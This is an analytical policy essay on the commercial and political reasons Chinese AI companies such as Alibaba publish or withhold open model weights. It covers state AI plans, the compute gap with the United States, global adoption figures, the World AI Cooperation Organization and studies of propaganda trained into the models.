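Alibaba can use free models to sell cloud computing. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, said in remarks quoted by Kotasthane and colleagues that open source "will drive demand for AI", and with it demand for the computing power to train and run models. Anyone who downloads Qwen needs chips to run it, which Alibaba rents out. According to 李's *阿里云AI大模型“狂飙”* ("Alibaba Cloud's AI models race ahead"), many large Chinese companies were running the open models on Alibaba's cloud in September 2025 instead of calling its API.

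In April 2026 Alibaba still earned most of its AI-related cloud revenue by renting out chips, according to FT中文网. Selling access to its models brought in only a small share, at low margins. Free weights therefore moved customers from model sales to the larger chip-rental business.

Alibaba wants that small business to grow. Wu told investors in March that paid model services would become a key driver of the cloud division. Caixin Global (2026) reports a target of $100 billion in cloud and AI revenue within five years, which would require growth of about 45% a year. It also says that Alibaba had assumed open source would pay for itself as usage grew, until the boom in AI agents exposed the flaws in that plan. Agents use far more computing than chatbots do, so Alibaba loses more revenue when a customer runs them on another company's servers.

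The other benefits of publication are harder to measure. Alibaba counts more than 300,000 models that other people have built from Qwen, and some of those people find faults or invent useful techniques. Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, said in August 2025, however, that publishing does not improve the base model but does help to find customers, and gave the example of a startup that builds a legal assistant on Kimi K2. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, by contrast compares Chinese developers to a study group whose members learn from each other's releases. But publishing also helps a company's competitors, so the group benefits more than the company that paid for the training.

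Open work also attracts researchers, as DeepSeek's founder argued, and they can be very valuable. An AI executive at ByteDance gave a personal opinion that Lin was worth $100 million or more, according to KrASIA's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead*. Publicity from a strong release can also bring in investors, but by the spring of 2026 many of them had become less interested in test scores and wanted to see revenue.

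Finally, publishing a model's weights lets customers run it on their own hardware when the developer is short of chips. OpenCode, an overseas open-source project, warned in August 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Flash was having capacity problems because of unprecedented traffic. Other hosts can take on that demand if they have the weights, although the developer may earn nothing from it. Kotasthane and colleagues doubt that scarce chips are the main reason for open weights, since Alibaba has more computing power than other Chinese companies and also publishes the most. Their argument fits Qwen's smaller models, but for most of its history the Max line has fit the opposite view, that a company with plenty of chips keeps its best model closed and sells access to it.

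Some invented numbers show why the same company might publish one model and close another. Suppose a model earns 100 while it is closed. Publication triples its use, but many users run it themselves or go to other hosts, and the developer is paid for only 40% of the total. It then earns

100 × 3 × 0.4 = 120,

so publishing pays. Now take a flagship that also earns 100 while closed, but whose use would rise by only half. It would earn

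100 × 1.5 × 0.4 = 60,

and the developer does better to keep it closed. More generally, publishing raises revenue if the growth in use multiplied by the share the developer keeps is greater than 1. At a share of 40%, use has to grow more than two and a half times.

Growth is likely to be slower for a flagship. Alibaba says the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 can run on a laptop once users have compressed it, so publishing it reaches people who would never have opened an account. But very few organisations can run a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, and many of them are cloud companies that would sell it to the customers Alibaba hopes to serve.

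The licence for Qwen3.8-Max looks like an attempt to change these numbers. If it made the big hosts pay, or discouraged them from offering the model, Alibaba might keep 70% of the use instead of 40%. The flagship would then earn 105, slightly more than if it were closed. Even at the 40% share, publishing the model would be worthwhile if it brought in more than 40 in extra income from chip rental.

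Small changes in the market can therefore reverse the decision. In August Alibaba trailed other open-model developers, so it may have expected a large gain in use or reputation. By November it had shown with Qwen3.8-Max that it could compete, and it may have wanted the API income from the next model. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the sequence of events and does not require any instruction from Beijing.

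### Companies with different businesses

Unlike DeepSeek, TikTok's owner ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. It builds its cloud sales around the number of tokens, the small pieces of text a model processes, that customers use. A company that charges by the token risks losing income whenever someone else hosts its model. ByteDance is also already famous, so it needs the attention that comes from publishing models less than a startup does.

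Moonshot and Z.ai are in a harder position. Tsai distinguishes companies like Alibaba, which sell everything from chips to applications, from developers that only make models and struggle to earn money from open source. Moonshot and Z.ai have no cloud business like Alibaba's to benefit from extra demand, so they rely mainly on selling API access and working with business customers to earn money directly from models they have also given away.

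Publishing a model can still make sense for a little-known company. If publication increases the model's use tenfold and the company keeps 40% of that use, its income quadruples. The benefit shrinks as the company grows and the people likely to pay already know about it. On this logic, a successful startup may come to behave more like ByteDance.

It is unclear how much these companies earn from foreign users, though some do pay. Zhang reports that Alibaba charged overseas customers $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens for Qwen3.8-Max, slightly more than it charged at home. Qwen4-Max costs a quarter less. Lv compares the $6 with the $50 that Anthropic charges for Claude Fable 5. At those prices, a Chinese company needs far more traffic to earn the same amount.

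Alibaba's latest results show strong growth but do little to settle the question. AI-related products brought in 17.92 billion yuan ($2.67 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026), and revenue from AI cloud and computing services rose 53% from a year earlier. These figures don't separate Chinese customers from foreign ones, or sales connected to open models from sales of closed ones. A foreign business that runs Qwen on an American company's servers pays the American company. Alibaba might collect a licence fee from the largest such hosts for Qwen3.8-Max, but it isn't entitled to one for most of its open models.

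Foreign income is a plausible motive for Alibaba, but the figures do not yet confirm it. The case for a commercial explanation rests more on chip rental in China and competition with other developers.

### Closing a model without a state order

American companies have closed models for similar reasons. FT中文网 compares Alibaba's shift to that of Meta, which has moved its focus away from its open Llama models. Meta's shift can be explained without the Chinese Communist Party, so the closure of a Chinese flagship should not by itself be taken as evidence that the Party intervened.

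The timing of Qwen4-Max raises the suspicion that officials informally asked Alibaba to close its flagship. Alibaba did so four months after Reuters reported the company's talks with officials on foreign access, and a month after ministries proposed the new export controls. If officials made such a request, Alibaba would have had little reason to announce it.

But Alibaba was already closing Max models long before those talks, and it published Qwen3.8-Max about a month after news of the talks appeared. It also sells access to Qwen4-Max through its cloud service, priced in dollars, so closing the weights would not have been enough if officials had wanted to stop foreigners from using the model. It would have served the narrower aim of keeping the files under a Chinese company's control, which is also in the company's commercial interest.

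Alibaba's decision to close Qwen4-Max is only weak evidence that the state wants exclusive control of AI. Suppose Alibaba would have closed the model with probability 0.8 if the state wanted exclusive control, and 0.7 if it did not. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.14, which by Bayes' rule raises a 50% belief that the state wants exclusive control to about 53%.

The release of Qwen3.8-Max in August is somewhat more informative, because officials had plenty of warning. Alibaba previewed the model in July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which Xi attended in person, and announced the release of the weights more than a week in advance. The state-run Global Times covered the plan favourably. At launch, the model ranked fifth overall on an independent index and second among open models. Officials had recently discussed this kind of system with the company and let the release go ahead,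 which is good evidence that they tolerated it, though the model still trailed the best American ones.

Profits in China, however, depend partly on the state. Kotasthane and colleagues describe government funds that put subsidised money into AI startups and cloud companies. They also argue that capital controls and state-owned banks keep household savings inside the country and make borrowing cheap. Too many companies then build similar models, prices collapse, and a developer gives up little by publishing a model it could not have sold for much. On this account, the state helped create the market in which openness became the sensible choice.

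Government customers can have a more direct effect, because ministries and state-owned companies that want to run models on their own machines will favour suppliers who can provide the weights. In the earlier example, a public contract worth 50 and reserved for developers of open models would raise the published flagship's earnings from 60 to 110. The company would then publish the model for profit, without being ordered to.

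This reply shows that state influence can coexist with a commercial motive, but it does not show that the influence favoured openness. Cheap loans and subsidised computing help a company train a closed model just as much as an open one, and a ministry can obtain a closed model's weights under a private contract. ByteDance and DeepSeek work under the same national policies but have made opposite decisions about releasing the weights of their flagships, and Alibaba made both decisions within a single year. General support for the industry cannot explain those differences, but a grant or contract that a company would lose by keeping its weights private might.

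## Official support for open source and the shortage of computing power

China's main national policy texts on AI have praised open source since before large language models existed, but they leave companies free to keep their models closed and do not make grants or contracts conditional on publishing a model's weights. Officials also have a practical reason to like open weights, because China has far less computing power than the United States and publication helps a country in that position. That reason may disappear if the shortage ends.

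### The official texts from 2017 to 2026

The official phrase "open source and openness" dates from the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), in which the State Council, China's cabinet, made it one of four basic principles for developing AI. Webster points out that the drafters could not have known where a Google paper published shortly before would lead. That paper introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In 2017 the principle meant that companies, universities and research institutes should innovate together and share the results. The same paragraph of the plan calls on military and civilian researchers to pool resources and use each other's discoveries.

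The State Council also wanted China to have a first-mover advantage and to become the "world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. It evidently saw no conflict between open source and either national leadership or military strength, so an official who repeats the phrase today is not renouncing either ambition.

Interconnects credits Premier Li Qiang with directly supporting open-source models in March 2025, six weeks after DeepSeek released R1. But the Wall Street Journal passage it quotes attributes that aim to the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency. The passage on AI in the work report Li presented that month (State Council, 2025) promises support for "the extensive application of large-scale AI models" and does not mention open source. His report a year later emphasised open-source AI and huge computing clusters, according to The Star's *China’s five-year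 plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026).

The most detailed commitments are in the State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), or the AI+ plan, published that August. Most of the plan concerns getting AI into factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. One of its about 14 supporting and sectoral headings deals with open source. The State Council backs communities where developers share models, tools and datasets, and it wants some of their projects to become internationally influential. It encourages universities to count open-source contributions towards students' course credits and in staff appraisals. In the section on global cooperation, it calls AI an international public good and wants the technology to be open-source and accessible.

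The AI+ plan, which the planning agency coordinates, promises more public money for AI in general but names no sum for open source. It does not require companies to release any model weights, though a university that ignored its advice on course credits would be departing from national policy. The State Council also calls for "categorized and graded management" of AI risks, which could later justify stricter treatment of the strongest models.

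The national AI+ plan sets no goals for the number of open models at different levels of performance, although Interconnects says it does. Interconnects takes its figures from the city of Beijing's plan, which encourages open-source base models but sets targets for models in general, open or closed. *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, a companion policy translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), promises a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem without defining one.

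China's current five-year plan, the fifteenth, runs from 2026 to 2030. DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) notes that it is the first since the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips. In the English translation published by the Austrian chamber of commerce, WKO's *15th Five-Year Plan*, the government promises to "strengthen the open-source ecosystem" and improve the mechanisms that support it. In a box on international cooperation, it says China will speed up the development of open-source communities with global reach. In the chapters on AI, it also promises domestic control over hardware and software, and "tiered management" of how people apply new technologies.

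All these plans contain numerical targets, but none of the targets measures openness.

| Text | Examples of what it puts a number on |
|---|---|
| 2017 AI plan | A core AI industry worth 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030 |
| Beijing city plan | Three to five base models, 100 industry models and 1,000 success stories by the end of 2025 |
| AI+ plan | Use of smart devices and AI agents above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030 |
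| AI + Manufacturing policy | Three to five general-purpose models in deep use in manufacturing; 1,000 benchmark enterprises |
| 15th Five-Year Plan | 500,000 base stations for advanced 5G; about 110 gigawatts of nuclear power |

Even a statement without a numerical target carries some weight in a five-year plan. Jernite, Chen and colleagues explain in *China's AI Policies*, a draft report by Hugging Face staff and others, that the plan binds government bodies nationwide. Ministries and local governments must each arrange how to carry it out, and central funds go first to the major projects it identifies. An official who wants a budget for an open-source platform can cite the plan until 2030. Luong (2026) finds in *Two Loops*, a staff paper for the congressional US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, that Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have each already invested millions in developing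 open-source AI.

### What Xi committed China to

Xi called on all countries to embrace open source in one sentence of his speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In the official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), his pledges for China alone included numbers, such as 5,000 training places for people from developing countries. He made no pledge about what Chinese companies would publish.

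He went into more detail on security and controllability, calling for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses, so that AI would always remain under human control. Near the end he returned to the subject to ask for constant improvement in measures to "forestall loss of control".

"Controllable" has several meanings in Chinese policy. Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, says officials used it in the 2010s for a loose idea of state control over AI technology, and from the early 2020s also for human control over AI systems. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies adds, in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The meaning matters for open weights because a ministry that wants to be independent of foreign suppliers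 will welcome a Chinese model it can download, while an official worried about misuse will be concerned that nobody can recall the model once it is released.

Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance openness against control, and traces its insistence on having both to a 2014 speech. In that speech, Xi called development the foundation of security and security a precondition of development. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) also contrasts Xi's praise for open source with his warning about the speed of AI, and suggests that limits may now be necessary.

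Others thought Xi had made a commitment. Semafor's *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026) reported that he vowed to challenge American dominance by releasing open-source models. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China made a more careful case in DigiChina's forum. Xi had reaffirmed open source even though many people were predicting that Chinese companies would soon stop publishing their models, because frontier models cost so much to train and the risks of releasing them were growing. Schaefer took this to mean that China was not ready to abandon open source. She saw a rare chance for Beijing to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology while America offered few cheap open models.

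Schaefer is right to give the sentence some weight. Xi could easily have left it out, and he would have been unlikely to praise open releases before an international audience if he planned to ban them within weeks. But she too expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. Her forecast is compatible with Webster's view, and it is far from a guarantee that China's best models will stay open.

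The wording also supports Webster's view. Sheehan finds a very similar line in China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. He had expected a stronger endorsement if Beijing were fully committed to openness, since open models are its best selling point abroad. Xi also quoted an old saying that a wise man "adapts to changes", which Sheehan tentatively reads as a hint that the policy could change with the technology. The Strategist observes that "open source" is a loose term in Chinese official usage. Xinhua applied it to AI chip design in March 2026, so the government could restrict model weights and still say it supported open source.

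Xi had begun to sound more wary of AI before the conference. On 8 July he told the country's scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword", according to Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026). His speech in Shanghai is good evidence that no general ban was imminent, but weak evidence about the models of 2027 or 2028.

### How publication helps a country short of chips

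DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. Cheung and Wang take this from a text posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, so it is second-hand. Liang was also raising money at the time, which gave him a reason to stress how much hardware he needed. His two-year figure is hard to reconcile with the Silicon Valley estimate that Chinese models trail by about six months, unless he meant the hardware gap alone.

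Other figures also show a large gap, though they differ on its size. Luong cites an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google together spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure and other capital in 2025, against less than $40 billion for China's main cloud companies, a ratio of about nine to one. Using a Bank of America estimate of $98 billion for China, the ratio would be under four to one. Luong also compares the largest training runs of 2025 with public estimates. The American company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train Grok 4, roughly 33 times as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max.

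Liang also said that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. He estimated that if the United States had the equivalent of 100 Nvidia chips, China would have five. China would need 380 Huawei chips to close that gap, and he named production capacity as the constraint. Money and buildings seem to be less of a problem, since Luong reports that data centres in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were only 20 to 30 per cent in use, despite offers to cut electricity bills by up to half.

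A developer has to divide its chips between serving customers and training its next model, and Webster notes that Chinese companies struggle to do both. If a company has 100 units of computing capacity and uses 70 to serve customers, it has 30 left for training. If it then publishes the model and half its traffic moves to other hosts, serving takes 35 units and training gets 65. Some of those hosts are American companies with Nvidia chips that a Chinese developer could not legally buy. Publishing a model therefore gives Chinese companies indirect use of American hardware, though only to run models, not to train them.

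This benefit conflicts with the commercial one. In the earlier example of a model whose income rose from 100 to 120 after publication, the developer's own traffic would also have risen by a fifth, leaving it with fewer chips for training. Publication frees chips only if customers leave, and the developer then loses their payments. Licences that charge the largest outside hosts, such as the one for Qwen3.8-Max, could ease the conflict.

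Outsiders can also improve a published model, or build on it without repeating the expensive first stage of training. Cheung and Wang see this as a way for China to compensate in software for the hardware it lacks. Luong cites a video-captioning model that ByteDance built from an Alibaba model and that became the most downloaded large model on Hugging Face in late 2025. But Chinese companies still duplicate a lot of work. Jernite and colleagues count 15 Chinese organisations that have published an original model with at least 250 billion parameters since the start of 2025, compared with four in the United States. If saving computing power were the overriding aim, the state would probably have pushed more of them to share a base model.

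Open-weight models also help Chinese chipmakers compete with Nvidia. Nvidia's position rests partly on CUDA, the software that programmers use to run their code on its chips, and on years of code written for it. To make a model run fast on a different chip, engineers have to adapt the most demanding calculations to that model's architecture and test the result. They can do this for a published model without asking the developer. Customers who already use the model can then switch to Chinese chips more easily. Liang told investors that domestic products were "rapidly dismantling" Nvidia's CUDA advantage. The five-year plan calls for joint innovation across models, chips, cloud services and applications.

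The Chinese government, the financial sector and the armed forces also want model weights so that they can run models offline, without depending on a foreign supplier. Cheung and Wang summarise an argument by two Chinese legal scholars, Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, that a closed Chinese model would not be enough because the supplier could still cut off an agency's access, even though the data would stay in the country and the model would be open to oversight.

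However, private contracts could meet the needs of the chipmakers and the armed forces without giving foreigners the weights. Public release is more convenient because nobody has to negotiate access and outsiders report faults for free. That helps explain why officials like open weights, but a state that considered foreign access dangerous could give up the convenience.

American law may have made releasing models abroad more attractive. In January 2025 Washington issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. Washington withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect. Zhang and Xu concluded that Chinese models could spread around the world in ways American regulators would find hard to block. Cheung and Wang treat this as part of Beijing's calculation, although Zhang and Xu published their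 analysis in June 2026, long after the releases began.

### The "two loops" argument

Luong argues that open models could give China an advantage even if its best systems stay behind America's. She describes two processes that reinforce each other. In the first, Chinese developers publish models, people around the world adopt and modify them, and the developers learn from the results and release better ones, which attract more users. In the second, Chinese factories, logistics companies and robot makers use cheap models in their operations, which produces data unavailable on the internet that helps train better industrial models.

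Small models connect official support for open source with the shortage of computing power. A factory can adapt a small published model to spot defective parts on its production line and run it on ordinary hardware. Luong cites Nvidia researchers who argue that small models can do most of the routine work of AI agents at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost of the largest ones. If they are right, American chip controls, which mainly target the training of frontier models, would do little to slow China's industrial use of AI.

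The evidence for the first process is fairly good, since the downloads and the modified models are public. The second is harder to document. Luong's example is a factory in Guangdong that used AI with high-definition cameras to inspect its products, which lowered equipment repair rates by 20% and saved more than 1 million yuan ($140,000) a year. The example shows that the AI was useful to the factory, but not that the factory's data improved anyone else's model. Companies have good reason not to share such data. Luong herself reports that Chinese data law limits sharing, and that Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie described the country's high-quality data as "fragmented and scattered".

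The argument is nonetheless important for judging intent, because it gives the state a reason to keep supporting open models after the chip shortage ends. But it applies mainly to small and medium-sized models. Factories in Guangdong would hardly be affected if Alibaba stopped publishing models with trillions of parameters, and they would not be affected if foreigners lost access to models that remained available in China. A government persuaded by Luong's account could restrict the strongest models and still keep most of the industrial benefit.

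### Necessity, habit and the people who would defend openness

The shortage of computing power cannot fully explain official support for open source, because the State Council adopted open source as a principle in 2017, five years before the main American chip controls. Luong places this support in a longer effort to reduce China's dependence on foreign proprietary software by using open-source operating systems and development tools. But that earlier motive was also a response to weakness, and Luong leaves open whether the approach reflects "genuine strategic preference or adaptation to necessity".

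A state short of chips has good reasons to support open source whatever its final aims. Suppose the probability of such support is 0.85 if the state wants exclusive control and 0.95 if it has other aims. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.9, so an observer who thought it 50% likely that the state wanted exclusive control should lower that estimate only to about 47%. A promise to keep publishing after China catches up would be much more informative, but none of the official texts contains one.

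Meanwhile, the government is trying to end the shortage. The AI+ plan calls for breakthroughs in chips and very large computing clusters, and the five-year plan repeats both aims. If these efforts succeed, Chinese companies will rely less on foreign hosts, and Huawei will rely less on published models to attract programmers. State agencies will still want to run models offline, but they can do that with weights that stay in China.

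Policies often outlive their original purpose because people come to depend on them. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has now tied some of its reputation to open models. Its minister, Li Lecheng, boasted in a March news report (State Council, 2026) that China had led the world in downloads of open-source models over the past year. The planning agency coordinates the AI+ plan and would have to explain a reversal. Academics whose promotion depends partly on open-source work would object, as would chipmakers that had tuned their products to published models. Sheehan expects people throughout the system to quote Xi in support of their own projects, and all of these groups could quote Xi's sentence on open source.

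Security officials can quote the rest of the speech. The leadership also showed in the crackdown on technology platforms that began in 2020 that it will override large companies when it wants to. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that state support has played a substantial role in the success of open-weight models, but see no guarantee that that support will continue.

Most of these groups could also accept a partial restriction. Academics could still publish tools and datasets, factories could still use small models, and the industry ministry could still count downloads, which come mostly from models that run on modest hardware. Among companies, startups such as Moonshot and Z.ai have the most to lose, because they have become known abroad by publishing their best work.

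## Influence abroad: adoption, a new international organisation and political content

Chinese open models have spread quickly outside China, and Chinese officials have built part of their diplomacy around them. If the party-state gains influence this way, it has a reason to keep allowing releases, whatever it plans for the most powerful systems. But it also loses control over published models, because people abroad can alter them, rename them and keep them indefinitely.

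### How widely people use the models

Alibaba announced in August 2026 that its models had passed 3 billion downloads. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that this took six months, but *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (CCPIT, 2026), from China's trade promotion council, treats the figure as the total to date across all platforms. The second account fits better with Hugging Face's figures, which show about 2.045 billion downloads of Qwen models in 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's.

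Download counts do not measure how many people use a model. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) explains that Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files. A company whose software fetches a model again for each automated test can add thousands of downloads a month, while a bank that copies the files once and then serves a million customers adds one.

Most downloads are also of very small models. According to an August report by Hugging Face, summarised in The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), models with fewer than 1 billion weights account for 83% of all downloads ever made from the site, and models with more than 100 billion account for 1%. One small model that helps software compare texts had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, about three quarters as many as the whole Qwen family. Qwen's lead also comes from small models. Lambert and Brand found that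 in February 2026 six small Qwen models had as many downloads as all the models they tracked, combined, from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax. When they compared large models only with others of similar size, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super did far better than DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7.

China's share of downloads depends heavily on which models are counted. About half of Hugging Face downloads are of models whose makers have no clear national base, according to Hugging Face (2026). China could therefore lead the United States with only 17.1% of the total, the figure in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. Its share rises to 44.2% in The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*, which covers only popular new models. China does better still in Lambert and Brand's count, which tracks about 1,500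 of the main language models and leaves out the small specialised ones.

| What is counted | Period | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| All downloads from Hugging Face | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Downloads of popular new models | 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| Downloads of about 1,500 main language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 35% |
| Traffic of the nine busiest models on OpenRouter | Week to 22 November 2026 | 85% | 15% |

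Derivatives, models that other people make from a published one, are better evidence that developers are using the weights. Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen in its August report, quoted by Constellation Research, with about 200 new ones appearing each day. Alibaba's figure is about twice as high. Definitions probably explain much of the difference, since in mid-2025 Hugging Face found 113,000 models that used Qwen as their base but 200,000 whose pages had a Qwen tag. Many derivatives are just compressed copies, and most models on the site have hardly any users. Lambert and Brand exclude one common type of compressed copy and anything with five downloads or fewer. By their count, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026.

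Traffic figures come closest to measuring use. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes customers' requests to the model they choose and counts the tokens each model processes. In the week to 22 November 2026 it handled 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. Six of the nine busiest models were Chinese, and those six alone processed 111 trillion tokens, or 53% of all traffic. The other three were American and processed 19 trillion. A year earlier, only one Chinese model was in the top nine.

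OpenRouter is only one marketplace, however. Its figures leave out requests sent through a cloud provider, a chatbot app or a developer's own API, such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's, and they miss companies that run a downloaded Chinese model themselves. Token counts also do not measure value. Yicai Global adds that foreign models remain highly competitive for high-value paid tasks, so Chinese companies have had trouble turning their traffic into income.

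American companies have adopted Chinese models mostly because they are cheap. 许's *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI，OpenRouter平台占比一度达到46%* ("Cheap and capable! American companies increasingly like using Chinese AI") reports that American companies sent 4.5% of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models in the first half of 2025. The share was above 30% every week from early February 2026 to that summer, and it peaked at 46%. An OpenRouter analyst said Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less than the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models. The startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek in June, and its chief executive expected to save millions of dollars within months.

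### Governments that build on Chinese models

Singapore's national AI programme, AI Singapore, built a recent model on Qwen, as Cheung and Wang mention. It had based earlier models in its SEA-LION series on American ones from Meta and Google. Singapore's digital minister has said the country wants its own version because Western models trained mainly on English may not meet the needs of Singapore and its neighbours. Engineers in such a project start from the published weights and train them further on text in regional languages.

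Singaporean engineers who build on Alibaba's Qwen3 inherit whatever Alibaba trained into it. *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project study by Colville, Yang and colleagues, tested a government-backed Singaporean model built on Qwen3 and found that it repeated Chinese propaganda in some languages but not others. The engineers can change the model as they like, but they first have to notice the problem in every language Singaporeans use.

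Japan's government has supported similar work. The economy ministry granted 100 million yen (about $647,000) to Abeja, a company that Google and Nvidia also back. Abeja is building on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 to make small models that work offline in factories and remote areas. It wants them to outperform Alibaba's own models in Japanese, so the grant supports a domestic competitor to Alibaba.

The Malaysian chatbot NurAI involves the Chinese state much more directly. Its developer, Zetrix, operates Malaysia's online government services and built the chatbot on DeepSeek V3 with help from DeepSeek's staff. It advises Muslims in Malaysia and Indonesia on religious law and everyday concerns. Zetrix also runs a joint AI centre with an enterprise owned by the government of Guangxi, a Chinese region bordering Vietnam. Colville and colleagues report that the project received 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion)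 from Guangxi. Chinese officials supplied money, contacts and a regional organisation to go with the weights, which gives them more lasting ties to the recipient than a download would.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). According to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (Xinhua, 2026), it will be an independent intergovernmental body with its headquarters in the city. Its stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance, and to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. The founders listed in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, as well as ten African and twelve Asian countries. The United States and the members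 of the European Union are not among them.

Xi presented the organisation the next day as China's answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended and called it a "natural development" of the governance initiative Xi had proposed in 2023. He also said a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI alone. His presence gave the organisation some of the standing China wants for it.

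Cheung and Wang compare WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded about a decade earlier to finance projects in developing countries. They think access to models will play the role that loans played for the bank. The comparison is weakened by the fact that a bank can refuse a loan, while any government can download Qwen without joining anything. Cheung and Wang partly acknowledge this when they say that China has already handed over the benefits. WAICO can offer its members something extra only through training, advice, computing power or access to models that others cannot get, and the draft export controls of October 2026 included privileges for members.

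China had already been building smaller arrangements of this kind. From March 2025 its planning agency signed AI cooperation agreements with at least eight countries, mostly in Southeast Asia. A centre in Guangxi trains models for Southeast Asian languages and introduces governments in the region to Chinese suppliers. China and Zambia jointly lead a group at the United Nations that promotes AI skills in developing countries. By the time of Colville and colleagues' study, only Chinese companies had presented their products to the group. Officials clearly see the demand for Chinese AI as something they can use, and they have put far more organised effort into this diplomacy than into the release of any particular model.

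The legal scholar Zhang Huibin goes further, arguing that the models will spread Chinese rules. Countries that receive strong open models as a public good will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it". Zhang calls this "using technology to carry rules" and considers it more persuasive than exporting the rules on their own. Zhang is a professor in Chongqing and does not make policy, but openly describes what some people in China hope to gain.

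The weights alone seem unlikely to bring about what Zhang predicts. A ministry that downloads Qwen usually gets it from an American website under an American licence, and nothing in the file commits the ministry to Chinese rules on data or censorship. The prediction is more plausible for a government that also takes Chinese cloud services, training courses and legal advice. At a summit in September 2024, China and African countries agreed a plan to improve AI skills in Africa, and Colville and colleagues report that African leaders accepted China's approach to AI security in exchange. Such bargains are common in diplomacy, and China could have struck this one with closed models.

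### How political content gets into the weights

A model can acquire political content at two stages of training. In the first, it learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. If the developer removes banned material or includes a lot of state media, the model will learn a slanted account of events. In the second, the developer trains the model on sample answers or rewards preferred answers, and the model learns to refuse some questions and answer others in approved language. A hosted service can add its own filters, which do not come with the weights.

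China's internet regulator requires AI services for the Chinese public to follow its content rules, so when a developer releases the same model abroad, users there get a model shaped by those rules. Training on sample answers seems to matter a lot. Colville and colleagues found almost no official guidance in R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained without sample answers, but some of the strongest guidance in R1-0528, a May 2025 update to R1.

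Their study, funded by a Swedish government agency, covers models from ten companies, some Chinese and some that had built on Chinese models. They asked each question three times, in several languages. They mostly ran the models outside the developers' services so that the companies' filters would not affect the answers. They looked for two patterns. "Hard propaganda" is a short, firm statement of the official position, often in the language of Chinese diplomats. "Soft propaganda" looks like an ordinary answer but plays down criticism and dwells on the government's achievements. Every company's models showed at least one of these patterns.

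Alibaba's Qwen3 was more restrictive than its predecessor, Qwen2.5. Qwen2.5 would discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre in several languages, though it followed the Party line on human rights in Tibet. Qwen3 refused questions that Qwen2.5 had answered. Its English answers aggressively defended the government's conduct in Xinjiang, while its Thai and Hindi answers cited criticism from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. This difference could mean that Alibaba particularly wanted to influence English speakers. It is at least as likely that its staff wrote most of their training examples in Chinese and English, and that the training carried over poorly to other languages.

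The researchers compared the published weights of Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Thinking with the company's international chatbot, which can search the web. The published model gave official answers about Xinjiang, Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom. The chatbot answered some of the same questions in a balanced way and drew on sources such as Human Rights Watch, although it sometimes stopped partway and refused. It also kept recommending a study tour of Xinjiang to people who asked about Uyghur cultural exchanges. The simpler explanation for these results is that Moonshot trained the model to satisfy the regulator and then gave its foreign customers a search tool. If it had set out to spread propaganda abroad, it would hardly have made its product for foreigners more balanced than the weights.

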